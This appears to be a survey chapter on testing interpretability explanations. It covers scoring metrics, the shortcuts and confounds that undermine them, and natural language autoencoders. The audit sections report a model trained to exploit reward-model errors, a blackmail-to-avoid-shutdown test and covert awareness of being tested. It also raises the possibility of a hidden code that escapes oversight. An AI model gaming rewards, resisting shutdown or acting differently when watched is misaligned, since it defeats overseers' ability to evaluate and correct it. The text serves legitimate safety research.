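Oikarinen, Yan and Weng tested 18 scoring formulas by damaging correct labels. Their Missing Labels Test removes half of a neuron's positive labels at random, as if the description were too narrow. Their Extra Labels Test adds random positive labels until there are twice as many, as if the description were too broad. A reliable formula should give the damaged labels a lower score than the correct ones.

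They ran the tests on neurons and other units in eight image and language settings, and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. To pass, a formula's score had to fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units in every version of the tests. The results for the real units include these:

| Formula | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels | Overall result |
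|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, random sample | 99.4% | 99.9% | Pass |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Pass |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | Fail |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fail |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | Fail |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | Fail |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fail |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. Three other formulas passed: cosine similarity, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve.

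Most of the failures come from rare activations. If a feature is active on 0.1% of tokens and the description covers twice as many tokens as it should, precision falls from 100% to 50%. But the false-alarm rate is only 0.1%, so balanced accuracy falls only from 100% to 99.95%. On simulated neurons active on more than 10% of inputs, every formula except recall passed the Extra Labels Test. Sparse-autoencoder features are active far less often than that, and people usually grade descriptions of them by balanced accuracy or AUC.

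The last row of the table concerns simulation. Correlation is a sound formula, but it works less well when half of the test inputs are the ones that produce the strongest activations. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng also tested, on neurons with known functions such as those in a classifier's output layer, whether each formula ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones. Correlation on a random sample scored highest, at 0.88 out of 1. On a mix of top and random inputs, it scored 0.66, slightly below recall.

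Passing these tests is only a minimum requirement for a formula. The tests use known labels, so they don't account for mistakes a language model makes when it applies a description to a passage. Replacing the random extra labels, which may seem artificial, with real broader categories gave essentially the same results.

### High scores for poor descriptions, and low scores for careful ones

Huang and colleagues tested how far high simulation scores can be trusted. They took 300 neurons of GPT-2 XL whose descriptions scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6%. To look for false alarms, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each description and put them into sentences. To look for misses, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether the description covered it. They checked the test sentences by hand and found over 95% valid.

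All 300 descriptions had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, but their average precision was 0.64, their recall 0.50 and their F1 0.56. For example, a neuron described as "days of the week" fired on a Wednesday but not on a Thursday, and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. Descriptions with higher simulation scores did not tend to have a higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1), though this may understate the value of simulation because the scores varied so little. The test also counted any activation above zero, so a description that was right only about strong activations would have lost recall on weak ones. Still, a user who took a score of 0.8 to mean that the description was mostly right would often have been misled.

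The opposite error also happens. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in work for the SPAR research programme, examined how Delphi, the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues, had described 50 features of Gemma-2-2B. They judged 19 of the descriptions inadequate: seven covered the wrong range of inputs, seven missed that the feature was mainly about the output, two were factually wrong and three were hard to read. For 27 features, they then compared Delphi's descriptions with ones that human experts had written after running their own experiments. The human descriptions scored 58% on detection, and Delphi's scored 85%.

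For one feature, Delphi's description, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%. The human expert's description also included "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. Since the human description covers "so far" too, the scorer probably had trouble applying the longer wording, as Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest. They found that weak activations, which made up more than 98% of the total, were much noisier than strong ones, so careful descriptions needed more qualifications. The sample is small, and they judged the quality of the human descriptions by their own criteria. Even so, a detection score depends on both the description and the scorer's ability to use it, and choosing descriptions by score will favour simple ones.

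### Scores on networks that have learned nothing

Researchers also average the scores of many descriptions to judge whether a sparse autoencoder has found meaningful features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this practice on networks with random weights. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made several random versions of each, including one in which they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. They trained sparse autoencoders on all the versions, sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had Llama-3.1-70B write and score the descriptions.

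In the largest model, fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower and the gap was wider. Heap and colleagues included a control in which a token got a new random vector each time it appeared, so the network had no consistent way to recognise it. Scores for this control were close to chance, which shows that the scorer was not approving every description.

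The result may be explained by the fact that a random network can still pass on information about which token it received. Features of the random networks tended to fire on one or a few specific tokens, so they are easy to describe, and a description such as "fires on the word 'because'" may be accurate. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as expected of more abstract concepts. Fuzzing scores did not reflect this difference.

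Heap and colleagues' result limits what one can infer from an average score. A high average shows that many features have descriptions a scorer can apply, but not that training produced those features or that they do anything complicated. To claim either, one would need to compare the trained network with a random one, using a measure on which the two differ. Heap and colleagues do not conclude that sparse autoencoders fail to find learned features in trained models.

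### Getting the answer without reading the description

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, asked how well one could do on these tests while ignoring the description. The main data were 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small. Each test passage had 17 tokens. The software had cut active passages around the strongest activation, so that activation fell on the ninth token in 91.3% of them. The ninth token was therefore almost always marked in active passages, but almost never in inactive ones.

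A simple rule is therefore to answer "yes" whenever the ninth token has a mark. This rule reached a balanced accuracy of 97.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language models that had read the descriptions. Neuronpedia does not store the positions of the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's code. If the marks in inactive passages were in random positions, the rule would still score 88.0%. Another rule, which only counts the marks and so does not depend on their positions, scored 96.9%. Inactive passages had 3.6 marks on average, compared with 1.9 in active ones.

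Chen also derives the best score that any such rule can reach:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ × (1 + TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of mark patterns in active and inactive passages. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they never overlap. When TV is 0, looking only at the marks gives 50% accuracy, the same as guessing. Marking inactive passages in the same way as active ones would keep the marks from revealing which passages are active, but Chen did not build a test set that does this.

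Simulation data have a similar weakness. OpenAI's files for GPT-2 XL list each neuron's five most activating passages first. Predicting activity on every token of those five passages and none in the others gave an average correlation of 0.227 on 400 neurons, while GPT-4's predictions reached 0.160. GPT-4 did not see this order, but the result shows that a scorer can get a respectable score by distinguishing active passages from random ones, without identifying which tokens activate the neuron.

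Chen found no clear evidence that the language models exploited these shortcuts. Only 16 test items per model could show whether a model was following the ninth-token rule, and on most of them the models gave the right answer instead. The shortcuts also didn't clearly change which features scored best. Chen cut new passages from ordinary text so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere, then had a commercial model called Jev simulate activations on both the original and new passages. The 49 features ranked similarly on the two sets (a rank correlation of 0.73), although the average score dropped from 0.478 on the original passages to 0.331 on the new ones. The two sets also differed in passage length and in the share of inactive passages, so the shortcut may not account for the whole drop.

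On the new passages, Jev scored only 0.013 when given the description of a different feature, and the best rule based on position scored 0.015, so the descriptions did help Jev predict activations. The study is a recent preprint by a single author, and its comparison of rankings covers one sparse autoencoder. The study's most useful lesson is that a score of 84% means little without knowing how a rule that ignores the description scores on the same items.

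Chen also found that Delphi's software used the same random seed to choose the passages for writing descriptions and the passages for testing them, so the explainer had already seen 10 of the 50 test passages for each feature. A description that merely summarised those passages would get credit for predicting them.

### The dataset illusion

The test passages usually come from the same corpus as the passages the explainer saw, even if they are new to it. But Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the same BERT neuron can seem to mean something different on each corpus. An explainer that saw only the Quora sentences that most activated their neuron could reasonably write "questions about the meaning of songs". This description might do well at simulation, detection and fuzzing on other Quora sentences, but it would fail on Wikipedia.

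"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" traces the illusion partly to the fact that sentences with similar meanings tend to have similar activations in BERT. Within one corpus, the sentences that lie furthest along a given direction are therefore likely to share a topic, whether or not the direction represents anything in the network. In a different corpus, other sentences lie furthest along that direction, so it appears to represent another topic. This would also explain why random directions in BERT looked about as meaningful as neurons.

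*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) offers a partial reply.

 

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* studies neurons that each promote one particular next token, a role that is less likely to change with the kind of text. The passages that activated these neurons most came from at least two parts of the Pile, a large mixture of text collections. This makes the illusion less likely for these neurons, but the paper notes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron activated most strongly in only one kind of text.

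The corpus also determines which features researchers can test. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through Gemma 2 9B and recorded the activations of 131,000 features per layer. On average, 15% of the features never became active. On the Pile, which is closer to the text used to train the autoencoder, only 1% stayed inactive. A feature that looks dead or very narrow in one corpus may be active more often in another.

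### A more careful test

A tester who wants to know how a description would do on ordinary text does not have to label millions of tokens. It is enough to measure recall on active tokens and the false-alarm rate on randomly chosen inactive ones, then combine them using f, the share of tokens on which the component is active:

precision = f × recall / [f × recall + (1 − f) × false-alarm rate]

A description with 90% recall for a feature active on 0.1% of tokens reaches a precision of about one half only if its false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. To be 95% confident of that, the tester needs roughly 3,000 inactive tokens without a false alarm. The fuzzing runs that Chen studied had five inactive passages per feature. If the scorer wrongly answers "yes" for one inactive token in 100, even a perfect description will appear to have a precision of only about 9%.

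Random text is an inefficient way to find false alarms, so the test should also include near misses. For the four-digit neuron, these would be numbers with three or five digits and years written out in words. The tester should report results on near misses separately from results on random text, because near misses are much rarer in ordinary text than in the test. Active passages should include weak as well as strong activations, and at least one set of passages should come from a second corpus, such as the parts catalogue that showed the description "fires on years" was wrong.

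Random controls show how much of a score is due to the description. The simplest control gives the scorer a description written for another component. Huang and colleagues used a related control when they combined the activations of 16 neurons with similar descriptions to predict a concept. The combination raised the F1 above that of single neurons, to 0.73, but 16 random neurons reached 0.69, so choosing neurons by their descriptions added only 0.04. Claims about what a network has learned also need a comparison with a random network, and any score should come with the score of the best rule that ignores the description.

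The scorer should come from a different model family than the explainer. Two copies of the same model may interpret a vague phrase the same way and agree on predictions that another reader would not make. Using a second scorer also shows how much the score depends on the choice of scorer. In the stored runs that Chen examined, Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 86.4% and Llama-3.1-70B averaged 81.2%.

A description could score perfectly on all of these tests even if the component had no effect on the model's behaviour. For example, setting the four-digit neuron's output vector to zero would not change its activations on any given text, because they depend only on earlier parts of the network. Every score in this section would therefore stay the same, but the neuron would no longer contribute to the output. Huang and colleagues found that, on most tasks, the neurons in GPT-2 XL with the best-scoring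 descriptions of a concept had about as much influence on the model's answers as randomly chosen neurons.

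## Training models to put activations into words

The descriptions discussed so far each cover one component across many passages. Explaining why a model gave a particular answer requires an account of what the whole network was representing while it produced that answer. Since 2024, researchers have been training language models to write such accounts. These explainer models take in an activation, usually the residual stream at one token in one layer, and respond in ordinary language. This is quick and can bring up things nobody thought to look for. But an explainer will write something fluent about any activation, and it is hard to tell which of its statements are true.

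### Learning from known answers

The obvious way to train such an explainer is to use activations whose content researchers already know. LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, works this way. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), each training example consists of an activation, a question and an answer. A commercial language model writes a prompt that gives the target model a property, such as a goal or a persona, along with a question about that property and the answer. The researchers record the target's activations while it processes the prompt, then fine-tune the explainer (train it further) to answer the question from those activations.

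*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) added more varied training tasks, such as classifying text and predicting the words around an activation. Each addition improved the explainer's answers on tasks unlike those it had trained on. In one example, the target model had learned to play Taboo, a game in which it has to help the user guess a secret word without saying it. The explainer identified the aim of the game and the secret word, "tree", from the model's activations.

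A correct answer does not prove that the explainer has found anything beyond the input. Activations carry a lot of information about the surrounding text, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an explainer could reconstruct that text and answer from it alone. If a user writes "I work nights on a hospital ward", an explainer that reports "the user is a nurse" may have recovered the sentence and guessed the occupation itself, whether or not the model had inferred it. Taboo is a better test because the secret word comes from the model's training, although the explainer might still guess the word from the model's hints.

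### Models that explain themselves

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, took their training answers from interpretability experiments instead. They trained explainers on three kinds of question:

- Which inputs activate a given feature? The answers were the descriptions on Neuronpedia.
- How does the output change if an activation from another text replaces the original one? For example, "Paris is the capital of" might continue with "Italy" after receiving an activation from "Rome is the capital of".
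- How does the answer to a multiple-choice question change without a hint such as "Hint: B"?

Training made the explainer more likely to give the answer the experiment had produced. It did not change the target model, so when a model "explains itself" here, a fine-tuned copy is explaining the original.

The target model for the questions about features was Llama-3.1-8B. A language model graded descriptions of 1,550 new features by how closely they matched those on Neuronpedia. Li and colleagues also had the explainers describe whole activations, which they had not been trained to do, and scored these descriptions by simulation.

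| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | Match with Neuronpedia, out of 100 | Simulation score on whole activations, × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, activations aligned beforehand | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, not aligned | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training, best of five settings | 40.1 | 43.3 |

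Llama-3.1-8B explained itself better than Qwen3-8B or the much larger Llama-3.1-70B explained it, an advantage Li and colleagues call privileged access. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier release, did just as well, and Llama-3.1-70B improved greatly once it had learned a mapping from the target's activations to its own. So it seems to help if the explainer's activations are similar to the target's, which is also true of a closely related model. The advantage also reduces the training data needed. With about 1% of the training features, Llama-3.1-8B reached between 71% and 89% of its final scores.

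Self-explanation was also more accurate on the other two kinds of question, where the target was Qwen3-8B. After training, Qwen predicted the exact result of replacing an activation in 64% of cases, compared with 54% for Llama-3.1-8B and 5% for Qwen without training. For removing hints, the figures were 83%, 58% and 9%. The trained copy of Qwen may not need to read internal states to answer the hint questions, since it can perhaps work out what it would answer itself.

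An explainer trained like this learns to reproduce the results of other methods, so it can also learn their mistakes. But it can do slightly better than its examples. In simulation, Llama's feature descriptions scored 0.45 and the Neuronpedia descriptions scored 0.43. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in the Neuronpedia descriptions. They still recommend checking such explanations with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

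### Natural language autoencoders

Nobody can supply known answers about what a model is planning or whether it suspects a test. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) proposed a way to train explainers without such answers. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress its input and then rebuild it from the compressed version. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the compressed version is a few short paragraphs of English. Chalnev had independently published a very similar method in March 2026, but the Anthropic team developed theirs on much larger models.

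An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the target. The verbalizer turns an activation into text. Its prompt is a request to describe a vector, which is marked by a placeholder. The software replaces the placeholder's own vector with the activation. The reconstructor then predicts the original activation from the text. It keeps only the target's layers up to the one the activation came from and adds a linear mapping after them.

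A plain copy of the target writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word, so both models need a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read many snippets of text and wrote down what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce activations from the summaries. Joint training then repeats these steps:

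1. The target processes ordinary text, and the software records activations from one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the network.
2. The verbalizer writes one or more explanations of each activation.
3. The reconstructor turns each explanation back into an activation.
4. The reconstructor's weights change to bring its output closer to the original. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for explanations that led to a closer reconstruction.

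The two models share one loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is the original activation, scaled to length 1, and ĥ is the reconstruction, so the loss is the average squared distance between them. A penalty also keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it learned in the warm start. To make the loss easier to interpret, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

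FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the mean activation. If the average squared distance from activations to the mean is 0.5, and from activations to their reconstructions is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7. An NLA that always returned the mean would score 0, and one that reconstructed every activation perfectly would score 1. After the warm start, the FVE was typically between 0.3 and 0.4. Joint training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the NLAs of three Claude models.

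The explanations also became more informative. Graders who saw only an explanation answered questions about the text and the model's behaviour more accurately, though some gains were small. On one set of classification questions, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

The method requires a lot of computation. Joint training for Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized Google model, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The verbalizer also generates around 500 tokens for each activation it explains, so applying it to a whole transcript becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens.

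### What the round trip verifies

A close reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information for this particular reconstructor to rebuild most of the activation, but not that the statements in the text are true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can identify an activation while describing it wrongly. In an example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the NLA's output described a passage about Korean historical records as referring to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a royal chronicle that the passage never named. The false description still points the reconstructor towards Korean history, so training can reward it.

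Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, found that an NLA can reconstruct activations almost as well as a normal one even when hardly any of its statements are true. They trained one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model, in the usual way. For a second NLA, they asked Claude to fill the warm start with statements that were related to each text but false. The normal NLA reached an FVE of 0.70, and the second reached 0.68. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged both NLAs' claims against the texts and rated 7.6% of the normal NLA's claims plausible, compared with 0.7% of the second's.

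One likely reason is that Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, even when told to make up everything else. Zhang and Turner also trained an NLA on only the final paragraph of each summary, which deals with the last token, and still got an FVE of 0.67. A few true words may account for most of an explanation's FVE.

Training removed content that didn't help reconstruction. Zhang and Turner added a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage to every warm-start summary, and it disappeared from the explanations within the first 12% of joint training. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it used up space without helping the reconstructor tell activations apart. False statements that vary with the text can help the reconstructor do this, and training gives no incentive to remove them.

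Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a released reconstructor to test how well different explanations reconstruct the same activation. The NLA's own explanation gave a better reconstruction than explanations of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But when it was compared with a copy in which one claim had been made false, the original did better only 60.2% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance given 35 such pairs and a standard error of 6.7 points. The originals probably contained false claims already, so the test shows only that adding one more often doesn't make the reconstruction worse. That is still a serious weakness in using reconstruction to check individual claims.

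The verbalizer and reconstructor might also develop a private code, in which certain words or the order of the paragraphs carry information that a reader cannot see. Nothing in the loss prevents this. In early runs without a warm start, some explanations turned into garbled text even as the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for a code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Denamganaï also found that rewording had very little effect.

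These results make a code based on exact wording unlikely. However, a specific false claim could still stand for a general theme by convention, since paraphrasing or translating an explanation keeps its claims. Another test gives a reason to suspect this. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a model rewrite explanations to remove contradictions, the FVE fell substantially. They expected a drop because the rewriting removes information. But contradictory claims cannot all be true, so at least some of that information was probably in false claims.

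The reconstructor can also be used to test an explanation's claims about the model's plans. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. The NLA's explanation of the activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, before the model had written the next line. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, edited related words to match, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model then ended its line with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit", though some of the lines were odd. The plan in the explanation therefore had some connection to what the model wrote, but the experiment didn't test the explanation's other claims.

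### Counting false claims

A confabulation is a fluent, specific statement by an explainer that has no basis in the target network. Researchers can count false statements about the input because they can check them against it, but they can't directly count false statements about a model's plans or suspicions, because they don't know the truth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from explanations of Opus 4.6's activations, compare each claim with the text and rate how specific it was. Zhang and Turner report that, in this test, 64% of claims about a text's theme matched the text, but only 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details.

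The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had some reason to expect it to fall, because deleting a true claim from an explanation harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim related to the text did more harm than deleting an unrelated one, so there was also some reward for false claims on the right topic. Both effects were too noisy to be of much use in judging any single claim.

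Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured the NLAs that Anthropic released for four open models and retrained NLAs for three. A language model split each explanation into claims and checked whether the text before the activation supported or contradicted them. It had to quote evidence for either verdict, and it marked all other claims as unsupported. The table gives the share of claims that were contradicted or unsupported.

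| Target model | Anthropic's release | Retrained by the usual method | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | – | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | – | – |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3% | 72.8% |

In the retrained NLAs, false and unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Zhang and Turner found the same in their normal NLA, whose share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6%. Anthropic's flat rate may be due to its larger target models or to different grading. In Zhang and Turner's other NLA, which started from falsehoods, training raised the share of plausible claims, but only from 0.08% to 0.7%.

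The percentages in the table probably overstate how often the NLAs are wrong. If an explanation correctly reported that the model was about to write "rabbit", the grader would mark the claim as unsupported, because the word was not yet in the text. An explanation can also be a good guide to the general content of an activation even if it is unreliable on particular facts. Given only an explanation, another model could pick the true continuation of a text out of ten candidates at least 95% of the time.

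Lek and colleagues propose Flow-NLA (last column) to reduce the problem. In an ordinary NLA, the reconstructor outputs a single activation, so its best output is essentially the average of all activations that fit the text. Text that rules out some possibilities without moving that average isn't rewarded. Flow-NLA instead gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards text that helps it remove the noise, so text is rewarded for narrowing down the possibilities. The explanations stayed about as useful and made fewer unsupported claims, but most of their claims were still unsupported.

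Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading explanations for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several nearby tokens, because those claims are more often true. Both rules are based on claims about the input, and it is unknown whether they also work for claims about what a model intends.

### Use in audits

Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, mainly to come up with hypotheses that it could test in other ways. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the NLA's explanations mentioned Russian long before the model switched to it, and even before the user mentioned vodka. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply in the original language, and they later found such examples. These examples are good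 evidence for the explanations' main theme because they can be checked without the NLA.

In another case, the auditors rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the difference. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on its own result. An attribution graph, which estimates how much individual features contribute to an output, supported this account. The explanations also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive the user.

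Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also tested whether NLAs could help an AI agent find a model's hidden motive. Other researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit errors in reward models, which grade a model's answers during training. The trained model had dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and the agent had to find the motive behind them. Without seeing the training data, agents with an NLA found it in 12% to 15% of runs. Agents without an NLA found it in under 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

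The verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so it may have drawn on that model's knowledge rather than the activations. However, NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned the odd habits but not reward models. This suggests that the activations mattered, because previous evidence indicates that the concept of reward models is present only in earlier layers.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) likewise recovered hidden knowledge by giving an NLA the difference between the activations of a Taboo-playing model and the original model. This revealed the secret word for most of the models tested. But these tasks each have one striking secret to find, and in a later test, discussed below, activation-reading tools did not help agents predict a model's behaviour.

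### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Safety tests are only informative if a model behaves in them as it would in real use. Models sometimes write that a scenario looks like a test, but they might also recognise a test without saying so. In one test, Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. It declined, and its written reasoning showed no suspicion of a test, but an NLA explanation included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

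To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had another model grade the explanations. A transcript counted as "aware" if at least one explanation referred to a test. The grader's results matched human judgement on 97% of 186 explanations. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned being tested. Anthropic reports 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The figure for ordinary conversations with users was under 1%.

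Nobody can look up whether the model really took these situations for tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked whether the measure changed when it should. Besides comparing tests with real use, they made two kinds of change:

- They added a vector to the model's activations that represented the difference between a prompt announcing a test and a similar prompt that did not. Measured awareness rose on all six evaluations they tried, and it fell when they subtracted the vector.
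- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were within the noise.

These checks make it very likely that the NLA detects something that differs between tests and real use, but they do not show that the percentages are accurate. On the blackmail test, the NLA measure was lower than the share of transcripts in which the model wrote that it suspected a test, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response.

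Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference but object to calling it a belief. A state that represented artificial prompts or the format of a benchmark would respond to the same changes. Some of the explanations that counted as aware support their objection. One was "Consistent with swebench task format", but a model could recognise that format without believing it is being tested, just as a student can recognise an old exam question without thinking that an exam is in progress. Explanations such as the one from the blackmail test make a further claim, but reconstruction cannot verify claims of that kind. To separate the two readings, researchers could give the model benchmark-style questions in a setting that is clearly real use, and tests that have no such format, and check whether the measure responds to the format or to being tested.

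## Testing an explanation by intervening on the network

Two explanations that predict the same activations may predict different results when researchers change the network. Researchers can overwrite any activation partway through a run and see how the output changes. These experiments can show whether a component affects the output and what information it passes on, which a score based only on its activations cannot show.

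### Adding three numbers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with a network that adds three numbers. Its answers are always right, but they don't show how it computes them. It could add the first two numbers and then the third, start with the last two, or add all three at once. If someone claims that one component holds the sum of the first two, recording its activations isn't enough to test the claim, because they may correlate perfectly with that sum even if no later part of the network uses them.

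Suppose a network adds three numbers, and an explanation claims that one component holds the sum of the first two. To test the claim, a researcher runs the network on 4, 5, 6 and saves the component's activation, then runs it on 1, 2, 3 and replaces the component's new activation with the saved one. If the claim is right, later parts of the network receive 9 instead of 3, add the third number, 3, and output 12. If the component holds only the first number, the network adds 4, 2 and 3 and outputs 9. If the component carries nothing that later parts use, the output stays 6.

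An output of 12 doesn't prove the claim, because each number in the first run is exactly 3 more than its counterpart in the second. A component holding the sum of any two numbers would also give 12. Taking the activation from 4, 7, 9 separates these possibilities:

| What the component holds | Output with activation from 4, 5, 6 | Output with activation from 4, 7, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of first and second | 12 | 14 |
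| Sum of first and third | 12 | 15 |
| Sum of second and third | 12 | 17 |
| First number only | 9 | 9 |
| Second number only | 9 | 11 |
| Third number only | 9 | 12 |
| Sum of all three | 15 | 20 |
| Nothing that later parts use | 6 | 6 |

Swaps of this kind can't rule out one alternative explanation, which is that the component stores the first two numbers separately and a later part adds them. The outputs would be the same in either case. To rule this out, the researcher would have to swap only part of the component, which could change one number without the other if the network stored them separately.

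### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation removes a component's contribution. The simplest version sets the component's activation to zero, but zero may be an unusual value for it, and later parts of the network may rely on its average. Mean ablation therefore replaces the activation with its average over some set of inputs, and resampling ablation replaces it with the component's activation on another, randomly chosen input. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) argues for resampling because calling a component unimportant usually means that it carries no information relevant to the task, and resampling removes any such information while keeping the activation realistic.

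The swap in the adding example is called activation patching. The researcher inserts an activation from a chosen second run, so the result can show what information a component carries as well as whether the component matters. In path patching, only selected later parts of the network receive the inserted activation, which tests a single connection. Researchers can also intervene on the weights, for example by swapping those of two attention heads.

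Steering adds a vector to the activations to change the output in a chosen way, as in the experiment that raised measured test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. Successful steering shows that the vector's direction can influence behaviour. But the added vector may be larger than anything the network produces by itself, so the network may not normally use that direction.

### Three demands on a circuit

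The most studied circuit in a language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the right name, here "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found that GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences, and traced this behavior to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that a name has occurred twice. Others use this signal to direct the attention of a final group, the name movers, away from the repeated name. The name movers then copy the remaining name to the output.

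Wang and colleagues set three demands on a circuit:

- Faithfulness means that the circuit alone performs the task as well as the whole network.
- Completeness means that the circuit contains every part the network uses for the task.
- Minimality means that it contains no irrelevant parts.

To measure faithfulness, they ablated everything outside the circuit and looked at the logit difference, the gap between the network's raw scores for the right and the wrong name:

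faithfulness = 100% × (logit difference of the circuit) / (logit difference of the full network)

The full network's average was 3.56, so a circuit that reached 2.67 would score 75%. Researchers also need to check that the circuit is minimal, because the whole network, treated as a circuit, always scores 100% for faithfulness.

Completeness is harder to establish because networks contain backup components. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, other heads that normally do little took over the copying. A circuit without these backup heads can be faithful, but when the name movers are removed from both the circuit and the full network, the network performs much better than the circuit. Wang and colleagues' circuit included the backup heads but still failed the most demanding of their tests.

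Circuits also often fail tests of minimality. Shi and colleagues tested six published circuits in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), and one passed, a circuit for completing the documentation of computer code. Removing 20% of the connections from two of the circuits hardly changed how well they matched the model.

Spare capacity also complicates claims about features. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 small's activations for the same name task and found features that respond strongly to particular names. Ablating one reduced the logit difference by about 0.7 in the expected direction. But when Munigety ablated fifteen at once, the model still chose the right name on 98% of prompts. The feature therefore contributes to the choice of name, but the model does not rely on it to make that choice.

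### Causal abstraction

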